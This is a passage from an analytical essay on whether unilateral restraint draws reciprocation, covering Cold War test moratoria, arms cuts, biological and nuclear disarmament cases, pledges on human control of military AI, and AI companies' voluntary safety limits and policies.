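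In August 1958 Eisenhower nevertheless responded to the Soviet halt by announcing that the United States would pause testing from 31 October. His deputy defence secretary expected the pause to put the United States at a military disadvantage, while his science adviser thought it would preserve the American lead. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was more concerned with how other countries saw the United States. He argued that as long as it insisted on testing, world opinion put no pressure on the Soviet Union to accept American proposals. The Soviet halt had put the American government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Moscow therefore obtained a matching pause without convincing the Americans that its intentions were good.

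Both governments had hoped to turn the pause into a permanent ban, which depended on detecting secret tests. American scientists at first expected seismographs to detect them with few inspections. But data from the last American tests of 1958 suggested that the smallest underground explosion they could reliably detect was about 20 kilotons, rather than 5. The United States asked for more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept. The agreed pause ran out at the end of 1959, and from then on the two countries held back without an agreement. The Soviet Union promised not to test unless the West did, and the United States said it was free to test but abstained.

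Suspicion of Soviet cheating then weakened the test moratorium in much the same way that actual cheating would have. In April 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because getting caught would do them too much political harm. A month later Robert Komer, a White House official, wrote that the main military argument for resuming tests was the growing risk that the Soviets would test in secret. The United States had meanwhile stretched the moratorium's terms itself, as Eisenhower had approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.

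In June 1961 Khrushchev met the new president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna. He threatened Western access to Berlin and refused to allow more than three inspections a year under a test ban. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that the main question was how to break off the test-ban talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. The Soviet Union acted first, announcing on 30 August that it would resume nuclear testing, and tested two days later. The United States resumed testing on 15 September, but it had prepared its series too hastily to learn much from it.

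The Soviets tested only two days after the announcement, so they had prepared while the talks were still going on, and many Americans therefore remembered the moratorium as a trick. In McDonnell's less one-sided account, both governments were looking for a way out by that summer. Berlin and the quarrel over inspections explain the collapse at least as well as a Soviet plan to exploit the pause from the start. Nuclear-weapons establishments had also pushed hard to resume testing, according to The Japan Times' *Threat of nuclear tests hasn't died* (2011). Britain was an exception. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found great reluctance to resume there and no strong lobbying by soldiers or atomic scientists.

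Judging by the Arms Control Association's yearly counts, the pause seems to have shifted nuclear tests to the years before and after it more than it reduced them. The two superpowers carried out 48 tests in 1957, 111 in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, 69 in 1961 and 175 in 1962. The average from 1958 to 1962 was 71 a year, well above the 1957 figure, though testing was growing so fast that the total might have been even higher without a pause. An AI company that announced a pause months in advance could expect a similar rush in its own laboratories and its rivals'.

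### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Other governments could easily check this, because atmospheric explosions spread fallout across borders. Within ten days the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline, and within a month and a half they had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard website, in the following months each side also announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe.

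The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it had worked. In his reading, the Soviets matched American gestures in proportion, and mostly psychological steps produced a real thaw. He blamed its end that autumn partly on its success, which raised public hopes too high and led allies, especially West Germany, to object. An American election was also approaching. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* is even more favourable, arguing that Etzioni missed further initiatives under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

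Others doubt the pledge caused much of this. An essay in The New York Review of Books gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis, which had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war eight months earlier. It also describes Khrushchev as desperate to escape the cost of the arms race. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public fear of fallout.

On the treaty, the timing supports the doubters. Both superpowers had finished their last atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, so neither was testing in the atmosphere when Kennedy promised not to resume. He also announced in the speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to high-level talks in Moscow. The United States had proposed the treaty's central bargain in April 1959, when it suggested banning only atmospheric tests, but Khrushchev had rejected the idea as "deceptive to the world". One reason, according to a Hoover Institution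 paper, was that Moscow thought the West would have a technical advantage in underground testing. The Soviet view had changed by 1963, and the Cuban missile crisis is an obvious possible cause.

Kennedy's pledge may still have helped two willing governments finish the treaty quickly. The later cuts in spending and troops are better evidence of reciprocation, because the two sides did not negotiate them in detail. However, all of these steps required little sacrifice. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more than forty tests in each of 1963 and 1964.

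### Gorbachev's test halt and his troop cuts

The United States had its own reasons to keep testing and never joined Gorbachev's 1985 to 1987 moratorium on nuclear testing. Lack of visibility was not the obstacle, since in 1986 Gorbachev let a private group of American scientists install seismographs near the main Soviet test site. That January he had also proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, with a test ban along the way, and according to the National Security Archive he received no immediate response.

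Gorbachev's next large concession had more effect. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever the West did. The cuts included 10,000 tanks in the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Western governments could track the tanks' departure by satellite, and journalists could watch it in person. In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed reducing American forces in Europe, and in November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft across the continent.

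The troop cuts were harder to reverse than the test halt. They also removed some of the equipment that a surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed, so a government planning such an attack would have been very unlikely to make the cuts. The cuts fit Kydd's account of a costly signal well.

By then, however, Gorbachev had also signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles and begun to withdraw from Afghanistan. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell during 1989, which gave both alliances much less reason to keep large armies there. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, so Gorbachev might have had to cut the army regardless of how the West saw it. That would make the cuts weaker evidence of his intentions, though they reduced the threat just as much.

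### The withdrawals of 1991

The fastest response to restraint in the record came in 1991. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked Moscow to do the same, but most of the cuts did not depend on its agreement. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The following year the US Congress imposed a halt on American testing over Bush's objections, so restraint can influence a rival's legislature even when it does not persuade the rival's leader.

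The quick reply shows that governments can act fast when they don't have to negotiate a text. But the promises came without inspections, so neither country could count the other's warheads, and nobody verified how far the actions matched the announcements. American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of its promises.

Both governments also had a pressing reason to act that autumn. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. Bush wanted to give Moscow a reason to collect them, and Gorbachev wanted them under firm control. Short-range weapons in Germany had lost most of their purpose once the country was united and the Soviet alliance had dissolved. Unilateral restraint is easiest when both rivals would like to get rid of a weapon anyway. Bush's announcement mostly spared them years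 of bargaining over how to do it.

### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Five months earlier, a Russian test had left more than a thousand pieces of debris in orbit. The promise was unconditional and easy to check, since radars in many countries would track the debris from a violation. But the United States gave up little. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it kept the missiles and its other ways of attacking satellites.

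Allies responded first, and more than thirty governments made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it. China and Russia voted against the resolution because they preferred a treaty against placing weapons in space, and they objected that the American proposal did not limit existing anti-satellite weapons.

Destructive anti-satellite tests are rare, so a few years without one would not show that the pledge had restrained China or Russia. Each country carried out one such test in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. At that rate, there is about a 59% chance that neither would test in a four-year period, even without the pledge. The pledge has had a clearer effect on countries that were already friendly to the United States, but most of them had no anti-satellite missiles to test.

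### Human control of nuclear launch and military AI

Also in 2022, the United States, Britain and France unconditionally promised the countries of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy, so they gave up only the option of changing it. Other governments cannot verify that they keep the promise, because a command system that requires a human decision looks the same from a satellite as one that doesn't.

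China made a similar commitment in November 2024, more than two years later. After Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Peru, the White House said both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary included the same point. Washington had spent months urging Beijing to talk about nuclear arms, and the two governments had held their first formal talks on AI that May.

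The earlier Western pledge probably did not persuade China. Xi had his own reason to agree, since a system that could launch missiles without him would take power away from him. The statement also did not limit China's arsenal, which the Pentagon expected to grow from about 500 warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030. Each side could make this commitment while giving up almost nothing, whatever it thought of the other.

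Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both wanted a human involved in any military decision made with AI, and that neither would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead and that controls on chip sales to China were getting tighter.

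The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which said that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether a person who approves a machine's plan in a few seconds counts as involved. The 2024 statement covers much less but is firmer, because both governments put it in writing.

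On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Until there is a text, a country that keeps humans in charge of its weapons does so by choice. If it believes that human control slows its forces down, it also has to trust that its rivals are accepting the same disadvantage.

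### Counting every reported event

Some political scientists have tried to avoid having to choose cases by scoring everything the superpowers reportedly did to each other. Researchers compiled the best-known collection, the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, from newspapers and other public sources, and placed each event on a fifteen-point scale from close cooperation to war. A country's "net cooperation" towards another is the sum of its cooperative acts in a month minus its hostile ones.

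*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) analysed three such collections for the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to the late 1980s. It used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each country's behaviour from what all three had done in earlier periods. Soviet behaviour towards the United States counts as reciprocity if it improves after American behaviour improves, by more than past Soviet conduct would predict, and as inertia if it continues as before.

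Goldstein and Freeman found both reciprocity and inertia in the behaviour of the United States, the Soviet Union and China, according to a review by Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), *Reciprocity in International Studies*. No country became friendlier after hostile treatment. A model of this kind would use a negative number to represent either that response or its reverse, in which a country becomes more hostile after friendly treatment. The result therefore also counts against the idea that concessions generally provoke hostility, though it doesn't rule out single exceptions such as the German programme of 1908. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, describe the overall pattern as a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity.

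When US relations with both Moscow and Beijing improved, those two became more hostile to each other. Restraint that calms one rival may therefore worry another.

The size of the response matters as much as its direction. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff's *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* examined Soviet behaviour towards the United States over 504 months, from 1948 to 1989. For each extra point of American cooperation in a month, Soviet cooperation rose by about 0.24 of a point. If both sides responded at that rate, an initiative worth 100 points would draw a response worth 24. The initiator would then answer with about 6 and the rival with a little over 1, so the exchange would soon die out. This may be why Osgood told governments to keep taking further steps. When Goldstein and Freeman simulated several strategies, the most effective was a version of Osgood's scheme in which cooperation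 kept growing.

Schneider and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why the Soviet Union became more cooperative in the 1980s. Gorbachev's arrival in power immediately and lastingly raised its monthly net cooperation score by about 35 points. They found no additional effect in the months when he announced unilateral initiatives, including the test moratorium and its extensions. Because the analysis measured Soviet behavior, it provides almost no evidence about whether the Americans responded, so it doesn't prove that unilateral restraint failed. Schneider and colleagues also mention an objection by the political scientist Alexander George, who thought the moratorium had too many conditions to count as a unilateral step in Osgood's sense.

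The strength of reciprocity also changed over time. In their figures, Soviet behaviour followed American behaviour closely under Truman and Reagan and hardly at all under Johnson. Other researchers disagree about whether states respond in the short term at all. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a study by Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward, who found that the superpowers mostly drifted around a long-run level of hostility and returned to it after each disturbance. They also report Joshua Goldstein's later work on the United States and China, in which each country returned less than it received. Russell Leng, who studied military crises, found that states answered threats in kind more reliably than they answered concessions.

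Reciprocity alone may not make rivals more cooperative, because it includes returning hostile acts as well as friendly ones. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) found that nearly all pairs of opponents with lasting conflicts reciprocated, but that reciprocity did not predict which pairs would become more cooperative.

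Event data measure restraint poorly because newspapers report missile tests and angry speeches but seldom report that a test did not take place. The scores therefore capture the announcement of a pause much better than the quiet months that follow it. They show that friendly diplomacy tends to bring some friendly diplomacy in return, but they do not show that a country will stop building a weapon because its rival has stopped.

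### The cases side by side

| Restraint | Condition | Could rivals see it? | What rivals did | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain orders fewer battleships, 1906–08 | None, except for one ship | Yes | Germany went from three new ships a year to four in 1908 | Tirpitz's older plan for a large fleet |
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | The US and Britain must stop too | Mostly | The US added tests, then paused from 31 October | World opinion; the American lead |
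| Joint test pause, 1958–61 | Each side free to resume | Less well than they had hoped | The Soviet Union resumed after nearly three years, the US two weeks later | Berlin; the dispute over inspections |
| Kennedy's atmospheric test pledge, 1963 | Others must not test in the atmosphere | Yes | A treaty within two months, then small matching cuts | Cuba; fallout; talks already agreed |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Extensions depended on the US, at least in theory | Yes | The US kept testing | An American decision to rely on testing |
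| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | None | Yes | A US proposal after five months, a treaty after two years | Collapse of communism in Eastern Europe |
| US nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | None for most of the cuts | Only in part | Similar Soviet measures after eight days | Fear of losing control of Soviet weapons |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | None | Yes | Allies joined; China and Russia voted against | Most who joined had no such missiles |
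| Western pledge on nuclear launch, 2022 | None | No | A US-Chinese statement after two years | Xi's own interest in keeping control |

The share of successes in this table is not a success rate. Historians write about restraint that led to a treaty or a scandal, but they have little to write about when a government quietly cancels a weapon and gets no reaction. McDonnell deliberately chose one success, one failure and one pause that began well and ended badly, which is a sensible way to learn how such efforts succeed or fail but can't show how often they do.

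Leaders also choose when to show restraint. Suppose restraint has no effect, and a rival becomes friendlier for its own reasons in 30 periods out of 100. If leaders sense this and hold back in 20 of those 30 periods, but in only 10 of the other 70, the rival becomes friendlier in 67% of the periods with restraint and 14% of those without. Restraint would look very effective. Kennedy made his pledge when he knew Khrushchev wanted talks, and Bush acted when the Soviet Union was falling apart, so both cases may make restraint look more effective than it was.

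The cases also aren't independent. Most involve Washington and Moscow, and the officials who distrusted Gorbachev's test halt in 1985 were partly remembering 1961. In most cases, both sides also already had the weapon, so neither could lose a race to get it first by pausing. The battleship case most resembles a leading AI developer slowing down while a determined rival catches up, and in that case the rival sped up. That is only one case. Britain was still ahead when the war began, but by then it had abandoned its restraint and ordered eight ships in a year.

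## States that gave up a weapon altogether

Britain could abandon its restraint in 1909 because it still had the shipyards. A state that has destroyed a weapon and dismissed the people who made it can't rearm as quickly. Suppose a rival begins to exploit a state's restraint and the state takes six months to notice. The rival gains seven months if the state had only paused and can restart within a month, but five and a half years if the state needs five years to rebuild factories and train staff.

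This exposure also makes the step a costly signal. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want reciprocation to choose measures that are costly and hard to reverse. They offer this as a hypothesis based on three American and Soviet cases. In one, the United States gave up biological weapons and the Soviet Union secretly built more.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), covers both lethal germs and those that only incapacitate people. It limits American work to defensive research, such as immunisation, and sets no condition that other countries do the same. Nixon kept a stockpile of chemical weapons for retaliation and promised only not to use them first.

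Nixon said publicly that biological weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics. His advisers also thought them impractical in war, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some scientists warned that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also faced pressure at home. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir of a former deputy head of the main Soviet biological weapons agency, describes daily pickets outside Fort Detrick, the centre of the American programme, as anger over germ weapons merged with protests against the Vietnam War.

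The United States was therefore giving up a weapon it didn't much want, so the step revealed less about its intentions. But it did follow through. Journalists watched the army destroy its stocks, and about 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs.

A treaty followed quickly. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

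### The Soviet programme that followed

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were agreeing to the ban. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, with reserve factories that could make thousands of tons of biological weapons within a year of being ordered to. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest such programme in history.

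*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet programme was making little progress in the late 1960s and that, by one scientist's account, the military considered closing it. About two years after the United States gave up its biological weapons, Moscow decided to expand the programme on a huge scale. The timing suggests that the US withdrawal provoked the decision.

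What is known of Soviet motives points elsewhere. The programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one. A secret decree of August 1967, more than two years before Nixon's announcement, had already called for preparations to match what Soviet leaders believed was a successful American effort. (The evidence for the decree is thin, since the former intelligence analyst who looked for it found only a reference in an archive index.)

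Soviet scientists also had their own reason to want the expansion. The state had suppressed genetics for decades, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind as Western laboratories developed genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered him the most influential advocate of the new programme. Many of them also named China as the intended target. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and Soviet planners worried about the size of China's population.

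Neither motive depended on the United States having stopped, and the programme's supporters needed people to believe that it hadn't. Some defence ministry officials saw no use for germ weapons when the country already had nuclear ones, and Zilinskas thinks the American decision may have strengthened their case. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, probably replied that the Americans had lied and moved the work to companies and universities. This account is largely inference, because the Soviet papers on the decision are still secret. If it is right, the renunciation was starting to reassure part of the Soviet government, but disbelief cancelled the effect.

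Many people in the Soviet Union did not believe that Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Alibek and Handelman write that Alibek's colleagues "didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement". The colleagues also noticed that an army medical unit at Fort Detrick kept growing. Nixon's order left room for suspicion because it allowed research into offensive aspects of germ warfare where defence required it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that were being turned into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

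The FBI and the American army made matters worse. Since 1965 they had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

Accounts differ on whether the messages mattered. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme, Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the United States was doing so. Two years later Leitenberg testified that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both can be true if false reports changed the size of one project but not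 the decision to have a programme. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and scientists. The Central Committee documents he had seen never mention the deception, but they begin in 1986, which is too late to settle the question.

In December 1991 the United States finally let a Soviet team inspect four sites of the team's choosing. Alibek, a member of the team, found two anthrax specialists at Fort Detrick, while the Soviet program had two thousand. He also found a notebook from 1973 in an abandoned plant in Arkansas. He concluded that the Americans had given up biological weapons. His military colleagues remained as suspicious as before, and one of them climbed a water tower to check that it was real. The same evidence persuaded some of the delegation but not others, much as in the survey experiments on costly signals.

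Alibek came to think that the most senior Soviet officials had known all along that the American programme had ended, which would make it more plausible that they exploited American restraint. Zilinskas thinks biological weapons appealed to the Soviet military partly because adversaries who didn't know about them couldn't prepare defences. A rival that had closed its own programme was perhaps less likely to prepare. But no known document shows Soviet leaders reasoning that way. The American renunciation clearly didn't lead the Soviet Union to hold back, but the evidence that it caused the Soviet expansion is weak. The convention did more to help Moscow cheat, because it didn't provide for inspections.

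The secret lasted until a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about the programme as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that his foreign and defence ministers discussed how to conceal it. His troop cuts and the 1991 nuclear withdrawals came in the same years, so a government can sincerely disarm in one field while cheating in another.

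The deception did the United States little harm, because it still had its nuclear deterrent. Leitenberg also found that the Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the American mainland south of Alaska, although Alibek describes plans to put anthrax on intercontinental missiles.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had between them. Ukraine had sent them all to Russia by June 1996. This was not strictly unilateral restraint, because Ukraine received reactor fuel, debt relief and American money in return. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it.

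Lawyers still argue about whether those promises were legally binding, but they had no means of enforcement. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees" so that nobody could read the text as a commitment to send troops. The signatories agreed to consult each other if questions arose, and to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

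Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. President Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that if Ukraine had just had a revolution, it was a new state, and Russia had signed nothing with it. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and later sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons, but they did not fight.

Many Ukrainians conclude that the nuclear weapons their country gave up were the only thing that would have stopped Russia. Others reply that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, the missiles were designed for targets in America rather than neighboring Russia, and Ukraine had no factory for making or refurbishing warheads. But the weapons were in Ukraine, which also had experienced officers and a plant that had built some of the missiles. Ukrainian engineers could perhaps have replaced the controls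 within a year or two.

During that year or two, Russia would have had a motive for preventive war because Ukraine could not yet retaliate, and Western governments would probably have cut off a poor new country that badly needed their help. In 1993 the American political scientist John Mearsheimer urged Ukraine to keep the weapons, because he expected Russia to threaten it and nobody else to defend it. He was right about the threat, but his critics were also right that trying to keep the weapons might have started the war he wanted to prevent. Ukraine therefore gave up the chance of a deterrent when pursuing it could have been disastrous.

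Russia's territorial aims in Ukraine predate Ukraine's disarmament. In July 1993, while the warheads were still in Ukraine, the Russian parliament declared the Crimean port of Sevastopol a Russian city. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet warheads and received nearly identical promises on the same day in Budapest, but Russia has invaded neither. Belarus became Russia's ally and Kazakhstan has stayed on good terms with it, while Ukraine moved towards the West.

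### Libya and the lesson North Korea drew

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States for nine months. In October the Americans and their partners had stopped a ship carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Within weeks of the announcement, an American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment and documents to Tennessee. Washington lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

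In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, who threatened to crush them. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain and France began bombing his forces in March. A few days later, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming with talk of security and better relations, and had then attacked it. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. When John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, its officials reacted so angrily that President Trump briefly cancelled a summit.

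North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before Libya's government fell in 2011, so Libya's fate can't explain why it built them. North Korea also had good reason to publicise an argument for keeping them. But even if the argument is insincere, any government that asks North Korea to disarm now has to answer it.

Libya's case supports that lesson less than the sequence of events suggests. Relations with the West improved for seven years after the renunciation, and the attack followed a revolt that nobody had foreseen in 2003. Libya had also been far from a bomb, with much of its centrifuge equipment still in crates, and might not have had one by 2011. It still had some mustard gas, which did not deter the attack. But Western leaders would surely have hesitated longer before bombing a country with nuclear weapons.

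### South Africa

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling soon after he took office in 1989, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in July 1991. No state has attacked it since.

The threat that had justified South Africa's nuclear bombs was already fading before F. W. de Klerk gave them up. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, neighbouring Namibia was about to become independent, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in southern Africa. South Africa also had the strongest army in the region. Some observers suspect that the white government did not want a black government to inherit the bombs.

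De Klerk disclosed South Africa's bombs only in March 1993, after the country had dismantled them. Other governments had long suspected that the bombs existed, but they could hardly respond to disarmament that nobody had announced. The case therefore shows that a state can disarm safely when nobody means to attack it, but provides almost no evidence that disarming calms a rival. After the disclosure, international inspectors could go wherever they asked and compare the country's uranium records with what remained. They found no sign that it had kept a bomb, but it kept the highly enriched uranium, which made the decision easier to reverse than it looked.

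### Why the results differed

| | What the other side wanted | Could others check? | Other means of defence | Promise in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 1969** | Military advantage over the US and China | The destruction, but not whether work continued elsewhere | Nuclear weapons | None, then a treaty without inspections |
| **Ukraine, 1994–96** | Influence over Ukraine, and later its territory | Yes, Russia received the warheads | A weak army and no allies | Assurances without enforcement |
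| **Libya, 2003** | An end to the weapons, and later to Gaddafi's attacks on the rebels | Mostly, though inspectors missed some chemical shells | A weak army and no allies | Better relations, but no promise of defence |
| **South Africa, 1989–91** | Nothing that required an attack | Yes, from 1993 | The region's strongest army | None |

Verification did not protect Ukraine. Russia knew exactly what Ukraine had given up, and that knowledge would only have encouraged a government that wanted to attack. Good verification helps when the rival is afraid. In the Soviet case, the lack of it let people who wanted a biological weapons programme invent a reason for fear. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill, Christopher Park suggests that states could still reduce such suspicion, without negotiations, by being more open about their biodefence work.

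The two states that were attacked were the two without strong defences of their own, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of weak defences from that of the rival's aims. They also can't show whether a binding promise would have helped, because nobody made one that carried a serious penalty. Russia faced sanctions and Western arms deliveries to Ukraine after breaking its word, but nobody had set these penalties in advance, and Putin may have expected them to be mild.

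Patell and Guest's proposals for AI face the same problem that defeated the American renunciation, because a rival could suspect a secret data centre just as Soviet officers suspected laboratories they had not seen. A state that gave up a dangerous use of AI by making its models refuse it could also reverse the decision much faster than the United States could have rebuilt its germ factories. That would leave the state less exposed if a rival cheated, but it would also give the rival less reason to believe the renunciation.

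## Whether AI companies matched each other's voluntary limits

An AI company can withdraw a limit even faster than a government can, sometimes by editing a web page. Rivals may still copy the limit if their customers and staff like it, but they may also ignore it or treat it as a chance to get ahead. AI companies have been setting limits for themselves since 2019, so there is some record of how their rivals respond.

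### Two models held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Other developers mostly ignored its example. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, and Google released one about seven times larger in October.

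Two recent graduates of Brown University reacted to the limit itself. In August they published their own copy of the withheld model, having trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing. This was provocation in the strict sense, because nobody would have needed a copy if OpenAI had published the original. But the public only got the copy about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI's staff.

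Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because a release might have sped up the field. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, treats the delay as a costly signal, since Anthropic gave up revenue to avoid starting a rush.

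Anthropic publicly explained its decision to hold back Claude only in the month it released the model, when the rush to release chatbots had already begun. OpenAI's leaders could hardly have copied that restraint before it was announced. The Atlantic reported later in 2023 that they had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If that is right, they were reacting to a rumoured capability.

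The Georgetown paper also caused a quarrel at OpenAI, where Toner sat on the board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the paper made OpenAI look worse than Anthropic. When a signal reassures observers about one company, a rival may take it as an accusation.

### Safety policies and their exit clauses

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. No major laboratory did. Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. The companies were more willing to make written promises than to pause.

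In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect their weights from theft, among other things. Sixteen had signed by the following summer. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have skimped on security because it is expensive. But the study counted only what companies had made public, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it.

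At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish policies on severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each policy was to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in March 2025. The other eight had missed the deadline, although publishing a document is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep.

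Most of these policies resemble the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it lacked the safeguards their level required. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the policy as the first of its kind and reports that other leading companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI published its version three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic's. Some of this was probably imitation, but the British government had also asked leading companies for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023.

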